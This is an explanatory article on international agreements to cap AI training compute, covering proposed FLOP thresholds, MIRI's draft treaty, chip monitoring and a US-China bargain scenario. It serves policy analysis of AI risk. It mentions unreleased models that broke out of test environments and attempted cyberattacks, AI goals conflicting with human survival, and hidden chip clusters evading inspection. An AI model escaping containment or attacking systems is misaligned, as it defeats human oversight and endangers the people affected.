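# Participation and stringency in international agreements on AI training compute

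## What an agreement on training compute would limit, and who would join it

An international agreement on AI training compute would limit how much computation its members may use to train an AI model. Researchers and campaigners have drafted several since 2023, mostly because they fear that people will lose control of very capable systems or use them to cause large-scale harm. As of December 2026, no international agreement caps training compute, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) places the international proposals at the conceptual or early negotiation stage. Governments and firms have adopted weaker or narrower measures, namely laws that attach duties to large training runs, American export controls on chips, and company pledges.

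### Training compute and the reasons for limiting it

Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* includes both pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of data, and the fine-tuning that follows. A similar unit, FLOP/s, measures how many operations a chip or cluster of chips performs each second, and multiplying this speed by time gives the total.

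A recent case gives a sense of the quantities. According to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), OpenAI trained its model GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 Nvidia chips for 90 to 120 days, at an operating cost of $500 million to $1 billion. Suppose that each chip sustained 10^15 operations a second, a round figure for recent hardware. The cluster then ran at 10^20 FLOP/s, and in ten million seconds, or about 116 days, it performed 10^27 operations. (10^27 is a one followed by 27 zeros, and each step up in the exponent multiplies the number by ten.)

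Proposals focus on compute mostly because 100,000 chips are harder to hide or copy than a file. Ansari lists three properties that distinguish compute from data, algorithms and finished models: it is detectable, because large runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity; excludable, because a government can block someone from buying the chips; and quantifiable, because operations can be counted. The supply chain is also concentrated enough that inspectors at a handful of factories could in principle track every new chip. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines for the most advanced lithography, TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

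Training compute is only a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are what people worry about. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, but there are exceptions. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, judges that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and made it a better model by putting more effort into post-training, the refinement that follows the first long training run.

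### Participation, stringency and compliance

Participation means which states or firms accept an agreement, and how much of the world's relevant compute they control. Stringency, or depth, is how much the agreement requires its members to change what they would otherwise have done. Compliance is whether members do what they agreed to do. An agreement can be high on any one of these and low on the other two.

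In a simple example, three countries train AI models. Without a treaty, the largest training run next year would use 100 units of compute in country A, 80 in B and 10 in C. If all three sign and fully comply with a treaty that caps each run at 200 units, the largest run in the world will still use 100 units.

With the cap at 20 units, B refuses to sign. C signs but gives up nothing, since it only wanted 10. A signs but cheats slightly, training at 25. The treaty lacks a major party and one of its members violates it, yet it cuts A's largest run by three-quarters. Meanwhile, B trains at 80 as planned and benefits from whatever safety A's restraint brings without limiting its own training, which economists call free-riding. If the danger starts at 90 units, the treaty prevents it, but if it starts at 50, the treaty fails because B's run exceeds that level.

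High compliance is therefore weak evidence that a treaty works, unless one also knows what its members would have done without it. That baseline also changes over time. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the cap of 200 units would begin to limit country A in a little over five months.

### What makes a limit strict

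The level of the cap gets most of the attention, but four other terms can make the same number harsh or harmless.

Drafters of an agreement have to decide which computation counts. A cap on pretraining alone would have missed much of what made GPT-5 good. According to Ansari, developers could also get around a threshold by fine-tuning an existing model, by distillation (training a new model on the outputs of an older one), or by splitting a run across places that report separately. Drafters also have to choose which chips to cover. Koopmanschap and Barten analyse only specialised AI chips, not consumer graphics cards, but warn that better hardware and new training methods will let more work run on those cards.

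Duration matters because a six-month pause would affect a company that has already bought its chips very differently from a permanent ban. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews a range of proposals on how long limits should last and how often they should be revised. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would forbid the most dangerous development until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to reconsider the threshold, and Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for revision as often as every couple of months. Frequent review matters because better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute. Without revision, a cap would therefore offer less and less protection against the danger it was meant to prevent, even as it restricted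 more of what developers want to do.

Agreements can also differ in how strict their inspection is. Under the mildest form, developers report their own figures. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on this, without any independent technical means of checking. Under the strictest, inspectors have standing access to data centres and monitor the machines with cameras. Intrusive inspection is itself a burden on members, because data centres hold commercial and military secrets.

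Penalties are the least developed of the terms. A regime could deny chips to outsiders and violators, or halt production at factories it cannot track. Scholefield and colleagues would authorize an international network of AI safety institutes to pause projects with unacceptable risks. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the enforcement measures in eight proposals but do not say what should happen after a violation is detected.

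### The proposed caps against the largest training runs

Four of those eight proposals, all from 2025, give numbers. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, drafted a full agreement with the lowest cap. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed a global "pause button" for compute. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, set higher caps and propose licensing for training below them.

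A natural comparison for the cap is the largest training run with a public estimate. According to Epoch AI, that is xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. The table's last column gives a rough estimate of how many recent chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach the cap in about four months.

| Proposal | Forbids training above | Compared with Grok 4 | Lower line | Chips to reach the cap in four months |
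|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP | 500 times smaller | monitoring from 10^22 | 100 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 50 times smaller | none given | 1,000 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | twice as large | licence from 10^25 | 100,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | twice as large | licence from 10^25 | 100,000 |

Grok 4 is probably no longer the largest run. xAI released it in July 2025, and at fivefold growth a year the frontier would have passed 10^27 before the end of that year. The rough calculation for GPT-6 Astra also comes out near 10^27, which would make the two lower caps 1,000 and 100 times smaller than the largest run and the two higher ones about equal to it. These figures are uncertain. Our World in Data gives a 90% interval of a factor of 3 either way for the most confident estimates, 10 for the middling ones and 31 for the speculative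 ones. Grok 4 is within a factor of two of 10^27, which is well inside even the narrowest margin, so nobody can be sure whether a cap at that level would limit today's largest models. It would certainly limit their successors if growth continues, and Infobae reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects the next run to use 400,000 chips. The two lower caps are 50 and 500 times smaller than Grok 4, and these gaps are larger than even the widest margin. MIRI's cap would take the largest permitted run back by nearly four years of growth at the recent rate, counting from Grok 4.

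Some proposals limit the speed of computation as well as the total. Aguirre's and Miotti's plans both cap the total at 10^27 operations, but Koopmanschap and Barten record a speed ceiling of 10^20 FLOP/s in Aguirre's plan and 10^19 in Miotti's. A cluster running at Aguirre's ceiling would reach the cap in about four months, while one running at Miotti's would take more than three years, giving other parties far longer to notice a run that is on course to exceed it.

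Earlier drafts mostly set lower thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP in proposals from 2023 and 2024, though many of these were thresholds at which oversight would begin. Some proposals had tiers, such as a draft by Tolga Bilge under which only a joint international laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP and no one could develop models above 2.5×10^25 FLOP.

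The European Union's AI Act already uses one of these figures, 10^25 FLOP, for a different purpose. Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit training at this level, and Miotti and Aguirre would require a licence. As Ansari explains, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and its developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A company that meets these duties may go on to train with 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP. An American order under President Biden similarly required companies to report runs above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

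Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10^26, because the frontier has advanced and the current threshold covers more and more models. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a treaty's threshold will have to fall, because dangerous capabilities will take less compute to reach. Both can be right, since a threshold meant to pick out the leading models should rise as those models use more compute, while one meant to keep everyone below a certain capability has to fall as algorithms improve.

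### Who would have to join

The number of signatories is a poor measure of participation in a compute agreement, because a few parties hold most of the compute. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a treaty with 150 members that did not include the United States would cover relatively little of it.

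China is the other state with leading developers, although its share is far smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten, working from Epoch AI's data, attribute 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China, between 5% and 6%. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. China's total is still more than ten times the number of chips OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. Even if many of China's chips are slower, a cap that excluded China would not cover a country able to train very large models.

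The next group of states matters because of what they produce or host. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have far more control over chip production than their own AI development would suggest, so an agreement that included them could restrict supply to non-members. Host countries matter because a data centre and its owner can fall under different governments. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, describe hundreds of major data centres under construction from the American Midwest to the Persian Gulf, and expect the world's stock of AI chips to grow tenfold, to about 200 million, by the end of 2028.

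The remaining states' participation matters more under a stricter cap. Few of them could assemble 100,000 chips unnoticed, but Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a facility with 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container. At a cap of 10^24 FLOP, almost any government and a great many companies and universities could break the rule, so nearly all of them would have to join or be monitored.

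Firms could also join directly, through pledges that need no treaty. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the laboratories within Google and Meta) together probably used less than half. A pact among those five would cover the companies most likely to train the largest models next year, but it would probably leave more than half of the hardware free for a newcomer to rent or buy.

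### Four positions

People disagree about which of these parties to start with and how much to ask of them. Some want the United States and China to lead a strict cap and quickly bring the rest of the world under it, as in MIRI's draft. Others expect restraint only from a bargain between those two rivals, backed by threats against cheating and rewards for cooperation. A third group would start with companies and democracies that are willing to act now, and try to add others later. The most sceptical would have governments warn each other about dangerous developments without capping training, or would have no limits at all.

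## The case for a strict cap led by the United States and China

The lowest of the four caps comes with a complete draft treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a halt to the development of superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt would last until researchers can build such systems safely, possibly for decades.

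Scher and colleagues worry that developers cannot choose an AI system's goals. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers automatically, and nobody can tell from those numbers how the system will act in an unfamiliar situation. If a superintelligent system had goals that conflicted with human survival, people might never get a chance to correct the mistake. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since governments already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, as in the nuclear industry. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task, though most respondents put the chance lower.

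### Why a lax cap might fail

Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, so regulators cannot set a cap by finding that amount and staying safely below it. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, companies can use small experiments to predict how much a larger run will reduce a model's statistical error, but they cannot tell from that error whether the model will be able to do something like AI research unaided. Regulators could test the finished model, but by then a dangerous model would already exist.

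Under a high cap with no limits on research, capabilities would keep growing after the largest runs had stopped growing, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^27 FLOP three years from now would produce a model that would take 27 times as much compute to train today. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, which is about two years' progress from a single invention.

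Waiting would also make a halt harder to enforce. More chips would be in more places, and governments might have built secret data centres. If a model that could cause a catastrophe already existed, inspectors would have to control inference (the running of finished models) as well as training, which would take far more invasive monitoring. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. Models have improved a great deal since then, which strengthens the argument against waiting but also makes it less certain that a treaty focused on training would be enough.

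Some AI companies hope that a short pause would be enough, because AI systems could do alignment research, which aims to make AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be good enough at this research or may not be trustworthy, while more capable ones would pose the danger the pause was meant to avoid. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they would rather prepare for a long halt and end it early than discover that a short one was not enough.

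### The terms of the draft

No member may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or let anyone in its territory do so. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval, and smaller runs do not. To get approval, the developer must give a new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, its training code, access to its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must both approve the run in writing, after checking that it uses only methods from an approved list. The agency can examine the model during training and order a pause if its abilities look worrying. It can also exempt work it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, even above the cap.

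A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, mainly to stop developers from greatly improving models that predate the agreement. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Scher and colleagues do not propose recalling these models, so people could keep using them and adapt them within the limit.

The rules on hardware are broader than the rules on training. Within 120 days, members must bring every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into declared and monitored facilities. Owners keep their chips, and large data centres can stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely. Members must give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and a broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify that it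 has been destroyed. Any factory must stop making AI chips if inspectors cannot track its output.

Members would also have to restrict research into more efficient training of general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, better AI chips and better ways to make them. The agency would decide which of this research governments monitor and which they ban. The ban would extend to funding, teaching and publishing banned work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to stop better algorithms from undermining the cap. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. Smaller teams with ordinary computers and a new approach to AI would be much harder to find.

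The United States and China would be the only initial members of the Executive Council, which would govern the agreement. The Council would act by consensus, and each member could veto the agency's decisions. In an emergency, the agency's head could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Other countries could suggest amendments, but the Council could ignore them, and any amendment its members agreed on would take effect without a vote by the other countries.

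If a member has credible evidence that someone inside or outside the coalition is trying to build superintelligence, it may respond with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, it may use cyberattacks or military strikes against the facilities involved. A country can withdraw after 12 months' notice, but during that year it must give up or permanently disable its covered chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it would still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

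### What sixteen chips can do

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job might use half of that capacity. Sixteen of them then sustain

16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

They would reach 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks and 10^24 FLOP in about four years. Scher and colleagues give half these times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume that developers train with less precise numbers, which the chip can process twice as fast.

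The table applies the slower assumption to clusters of other sizes. Its last column gives the dates by which Scher and colleagues expect governments to have registered clusters of each size, counted from the day the agreement enters into force.

| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2 days | day 1 |
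| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 2 days | 8 months | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years | year 2 |

The limit makes a forbidden training run on unregistered hardware very slow, but not impossible. It gives less protection against the other offences, because the owner of 16 chips could start an unapproved run and pass 10^22 FLOP within two weeks, or break the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in about five months. The treaty text gives members 120 days to bring in every covered cluster, but Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 16 to 100 chips to take up to two years. During that delay, a hidden cluster of 99 chips could reach the cap in about eight months.

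A lower limit would close some of these gaps but would be harder for inspectors to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many, and the limit would mostly spare hobbyists. To stop people from combining several small clusters, the draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections or are used together on a task.

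If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, after two years sixteen chips could do what takes 144 today. To keep the same protection, members would have to lower the limit to fewer than two chips, and inspectors would soon be looking for ordinary computers. The cluster limit therefore depends on the restrictions on research. One reader of MIRI's explanation of the thresholds thought superintelligence might need only 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in little more than a day. No plausible inspection system could enforce a cap that low, and the reader concluded that a plan should not depend on enforcing one.

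### Why some countries could stay outside

Scher and colleagues say that a halt must cover all countries. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. Yet MIRI also argues that the agreement could succeed even if some countries do not join. These claims are compatible if members can prevent dangerous training in non-member countries.

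The United States and China would limit AI training in countries outside the agreement mainly by controlling chips. A coalition of the two countries and their close allies would include the companies that make the most advanced lithography machines, processors and memory. Members would deny outsiders both AI chips and the equipment to make them. Outsiders could still rent computing power from data centres in member countries, but inspectors would monitor how they used it. Outsiders' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete, so the coalition would control a growing share of the world's useful hardware even if nobody else joined.

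Members would also forbid their citizens and companies to help with banned research abroad. Otherwise, a country with few experts could gain a great deal by hiring a handful of leading researchers. MIRI proposes funding safer work for former AI developers, partly to make them more expensive to recruit, and having members arrest people who violate this ban in another country.

The argument is persuasive for the many countries that have few advanced chips and cannot make them. It is less persuasive for China, which is developing its own chip supply chain. Scher and colleagues also estimate that China had probably already received between 100,000 and 1 million smuggled H100s. A partial coalition of this kind can do without most countries, but it needs China to join because the United States and its allies could slow China down by withholding hardware but could not count on stopping it.

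Even a few countries outside the coalition would create problems for it. MIRI notes that members would have to pay to monitor these countries, and that a member could secretly move its own research to one of them. Companies outside the coalition could undercut those that pay to comply, which would give firms everywhere a reason to lobby against joining. Research outside the coalition could eventually cancel out the members' advantage in hardware, though MIRI expects this to take a country with little compute many years.

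The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a discouraging precedent. It has 191 parties, and Scher and colleagues note that it generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states. But India, Pakistan and Israel acquired weapons without signing it, and North Korea did so after withdrawing. A similar record would be a failure for an agreement that cannot allow even one country to build superintelligence. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) points out shortcomings in the comparison with nonproliferation treaties and favors a comparison with the defensive military coalitions that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

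### What members would give up

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead. American companies could no longer train models at close to the scale of their current ones, and Chinese inspectors could refuse permission for much smaller runs. But the United States would keep its hardware advantage, because its companies hold most of the world's AI compute. They could also continue to sell access to existing models.

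China would give up the chance to overtake the United States. The limits on research would also hold back its chip industry, which is still trying to match foreign manufacturers. Transfers of chipmaking equipment between members would need the Council's consensus, so the United States could continue to block China's access to the best machines. In return, China would get an equal say over the world's AI development despite having only 5% to 6% of the frontier chips. This large political gain may make the terms more attractive to China than to the United States.

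Inspections could expose both countries' secrets, because inspectors would see training code and data, and some covered clusters belong to armed forces and intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and rely more on automated checks there, but they recognise that unequal inspections could seem unfair and weaken support for the agreement.

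Smaller countries would get access to supervised chips, some help with costs, and protection from a danger they could not prevent alone, but they would have no vote on the rules. The draft leaves open the possibility that a country with particular influence over the supply chain might negotiate a seat on the Council. Taiwan has such influence, but its disputed status complicates membership. Scher and colleagues suggest a separate arrangement for Taiwan, like the one through which it already accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

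A strict cap would deprive everyone of whatever benefits more capable AI might have brought, and Scher and colleagues also expect costs to industry and financial markets. They concede that governments could abuse the power to monitor computing and researchers. They think the present course is more dangerous, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. But that comparison assumes that, without a cap, someone would build one and keep it under control.

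Since neither government would accept all this now, Scher and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a gradual path. The two countries would start by tracking chips and promising not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Then they would set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports each year and notify each other of large training runs. Next, they would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them, while other countries began making their own commitments. The full agreement would come only after these steps. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that political support can arrive suddenly, perhaps after an alarming near miss.

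A gradual approach would give the two governments time to build trust, but the cap would become less protective in the meantime. MIRI assumed the agreement would take effect within one to two years. If training efficiency triples each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now would be as productive as one of 9 × 10^24 FLOP today.

### An earlier treaty with the same cap

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil had already proposed a ban above 10^24 FLOP, with regulation starting at 10^21. Their treaty was stricter than MIRI's in one respect, since it would have banned possessing and using models above the cap as well as developing them. In most other respects it was much milder. Members would have reported their own hardware and promised to negotiate over independent inspections and an international agency. It had no sanctions against outsiders, and a country could have left after six months without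 surrendering any chips.

The treaty would also have entered into force once any two countries had ratified it, so two states with no large data centres could have started it without affecting the world's largest training runs. MIRI's draft has the same cap, but it makes the participation of the two leading AI powers essential and gives them the means to enforce it. Miotti has since proposed a cap a thousand times higher, in *A Narrow Path*.

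### Whether a superpower would sign terms it could not leave

Either superpower could formally withdraw, but it would first have to surrender its AI infrastructure, and it would have promised in advance not to retaliate against a proportionate attack on its data centres. Other treaties are far easier to leave. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice and the Outer Space Treaty one year. Scher and colleagues say their withdrawal conditions go beyond anything they readily found in earlier agreements.

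MIRI argues that each side would need to know that the other could not use the treaty to prepare for a sudden race. A country that joined, built up a chip industry and then withdrew would be more dangerous than one that had never joined. MIRI also argues that countries would lose by staying out, because they would have few chips and would face sabotage if they tried to build superintelligence.

That second argument applies to a country deciding whether to join an existing coalition. It is weaker for the first two members, because if either the United States or China refuses, no coalition exists to pressure it. Both governments would have to believe that superintelligence was dangerous enough to justify the loss of freedom. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither was concerned enough in mid-2025, but they expect this to change if leaders come to understand the risk.

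The terms also bind the superpowers less than they appear to. A challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice, requires the Council's consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. Either could presumably also stop the Council from declaring it in violation. Each would then have to rely on its own intelligence and on the threat of action against the other's data centres, which a member can take without first asking the Council. These vetoes should make the treaty easier for a superpower to sign, but they give each less assurance that the other is complying.

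Scher and colleagues mention stronger guarantees that they left out of the draft. Each country could have a switch that permanently disabled the other's chips, or both could place important data centres in third countries that would seize the equipment if either withdrew. These measures would make a sudden race much harder, but they would require each government to trust its rival, or a third country, with the power to shut down its AI industry.

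### Whether the cap is unnecessarily low

Training Grok 4 used about 500 times as much compute as the draft would permit, and sixteen chips would need nearly 2,000 years to repeat the run. Since neither Grok 4 nor its rivals have caused a catastrophe, someone who supports a halt could still ask why new models should not be allowed to reach the level of existing ones.

MIRI agrees that the frontier models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, and that an unnecessarily low cap would sacrifice a lot of value. But it compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake hard. Existing models would remain available, so the main loss would be further improvement. MIRI also thinks the frontier may already be close to some dangerous abilities. AI companies had said they could not rule out their models giving novices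 substantial help with biological or chemical weapons.

Comparing compute also overstates the difference in capability. Scher and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120B, which were near the state of the art in August 2025, used only three to five times as much compute as the cap allows. A developer working at the cap with 2025 methods could still produce a fairly capable model, for around a million dollars by MIRI's estimate.

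How much margin the world needs depends largely on whether the research restrictions work. If they failed completely and algorithms improved threefold a year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would match Grok 4's 5×10^26 after about 5.7 years, and a run of 10^25 would do so after 3.6 years. MIRI believes recent progress has been faster than threefold, and at tenfold a year the 10^24 run would match Grok 4 after only 2.7 years. But if the restrictions worked well, a cap closer to the frontier would allow more useful models without letting capabilities grow much further. The case for a cap as low as 10^24 is therefore strongest for people who expect some banned research to continue.

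The parties could revise the cap later, which helps MIRI's case, though revision would not be easy because either superpower could veto a lasting change in either direction. If the first cap proved too low, some useful models would go untrained while the two governments argued. If it proved too high, a government benefiting from the extra compute could block a reduction until someone had trained a dangerous model.

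## The case for a bargain between the two rivals, with threats and rewards

MIRI works out how low a cap must be to keep people safe and expects governments to accept it once they understand the danger. Other writers base the terms on what the United States and China would each agree to.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), a philosopher and a legal scholar, argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not sign a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, which need not involve stopping training. They conclude that the United States should be ready to throttle trade and should use that threat to get a deal that binds both countries. They wrote in October 2026, after several unreleased models broke out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks, and after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI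 called for slower development.

The proposal needs both the threat and the offer of equal terms. A government that expects to win the race might refuse equal terms without a threat, and any government will refuse terms that are worse for it than the threatened punishment.

### How a threat could make an equal deal acceptable

A made-up example shows how this could work. Suppose each government values leading in AI at 100, an equal position at 60, permanent second place at 20 and disaster at 0. China thinks that if the race continues, it has a 60% chance of leading, a 30% chance of coming second and a 10% chance of disaster. Racing is then worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 66. If the United States throttles trade, China's chance of leading falls to 20% and of coming second rises to 70%, so racing is worth 34.

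The United States estimates the chance of disaster at 20%. It estimates its own chance of leading at 50% if it does not throttle China and 70% if it does, but it would lose 15 from Chinese retaliation.

| | Worth to China | Worth to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Race without throttling | 66 | 56 |
| Race with throttling | 34 | 57 |
| Equal deal | 60 | 60 |
| Deal that keeps China second | 20 | 100 |

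China accepts an equal deal only under the threat, because otherwise it expects to do better by racing. It still refuses permanent second place, because even a throttled race is worth more to it.

The American side of the example works only if the loss to the United States from retaliation falls in a narrow range, between 12 and 16. Above 16, throttling would leave the United States worse off than doing nothing, so China could ignore the threat. Below 12, the United States would rather throttle and race than share the lead. A greater fear of disaster would widen this range, because it makes racing less attractive even to the country that is ahead.

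### What the United States could withhold

Computing hardware is the most obvious candidate. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and Chinese factories cannot make enough advanced chips to meet demand at home. Chinese officials insist publicly that the country has no interest in American chips, but analysts there privately admit that its AI firms would suffer greatly without them, according to Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics*.

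Chinese firms have also rented American chips in other countries. In November 2026 the Trump administration issued a rule against overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution* calls the blow to China severe and notes that the Hang Seng Tech index of Chinese technology shares had fallen 13% in two weeks.

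American research is harder to withhold, but it may matter almost as much. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not closely follow American ones. They can train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked, and benefit from stolen secrets.

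China has already shown that it can retaliate effectively. In 2025 it threatened to cut off supplies of rare-earth elements, and President Trump lowered his tariffs and sought a truce.

The Trump administration has also given China reasons to doubt that it would hold chips back for the sake of an AI treaty. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD resume selling AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman 2026, *A Strategy of Extraction*). That December it allowed sales of the more powerful H200, and Trump seemed to have got nothing from China in return, according to a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025).

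American politics may make the threat more believable. Chinese scholars expect that if Congress restrains American developers, it will take matching steps against Chinese ones, because politicians would not want to be accused of handing China a victory. But the same pressure makes it harder for the United States to promise that trade will continue if China signs. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* expects Congress to add further export controls to the annual defence bill, and a president cannot easily offer to lift controls that Congress has written into law. If China expects throttling whether or not it signs, the threat gives it no reason to sign.

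Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) presents American policy as a choice between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement of the controls, but considers a middle path more likely than either. Goldstein and Salib's strategy would require some of both, because the United States would have to enforce the controls firmly enough to hurt China and then be willing to trade them away.

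### Plan A, from 2029 to 2040

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a deal on equal terms, year by year, in *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). *AI 2040* presents this course, called Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that the American government makes good decisions, while China behaves as they think it really would, which includes trying to cheat when it would benefit.

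In the scenario, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, about a year before someone would otherwise have built superintelligence. Each publicly declares its computing infrastructure, and all new training stops while existing models keep running. By 2030 most of the world's countries have joined a consortium, according to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* (2026). Training then resumes under a ceiling on capabilities, which the United States and China raise at the same time and rate. In 2035 they stop raising it, with AI at about the level of the best human experts, and researchers use these systems to work on alignment. In 2040 the governments relax the limits, once they are confident that they can train AI safely and check that they have done so, and development towards superintelligence restarts.

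Plan A is therefore stricter at first than MIRI's draft, which would always permit small training runs, but much looser later, when it would allow training far above MIRI's cap.

Kokotajlo and colleagues doubt any treaty would last long enough to sustain a permanent halt, so they do not want one. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) cites the START nuclear treaties, which lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. A long halt would also give hidden projects more time, and better chips and algorithms would make them harder to find. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that someone who expects the deal to be stable, and who thinks more capable AI would add little to safety research, should prefer the longer halt.

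The two governments would control the chips together. Their inspectors would make sure that factories sold only to licensed customers, and use sales records to find existing chips. Owners would move nearly all of these existing chips into data centres that the other country could audit. The monitoring equipment would take one to two years to develop. Kokotajlo estimates that it would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

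The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. If 1.5% of China's 1.12 million frontier chips went untraced, that would leave about 17,000 hidden. At 10^15 operations a second each, they would match the compute used to train Grok 4 in just under a year. By 2029, with more chips in the world, a hidden 1.5% could do it faster. Plan A's safety therefore depends on hidden projects staying far behind the open ones. Kokotajlo and colleagues calculate that a project of this size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

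Companies at the frontier would also have to publish their algorithms and let outsiders use their models. They would not release the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because a hidden project could use these to catch up. These rules would bring dozens of companies around the world to the frontier. The leading American developers would lose most of their advantage, and Kokotajlo and colleagues expect them to oppose the plan strongly.

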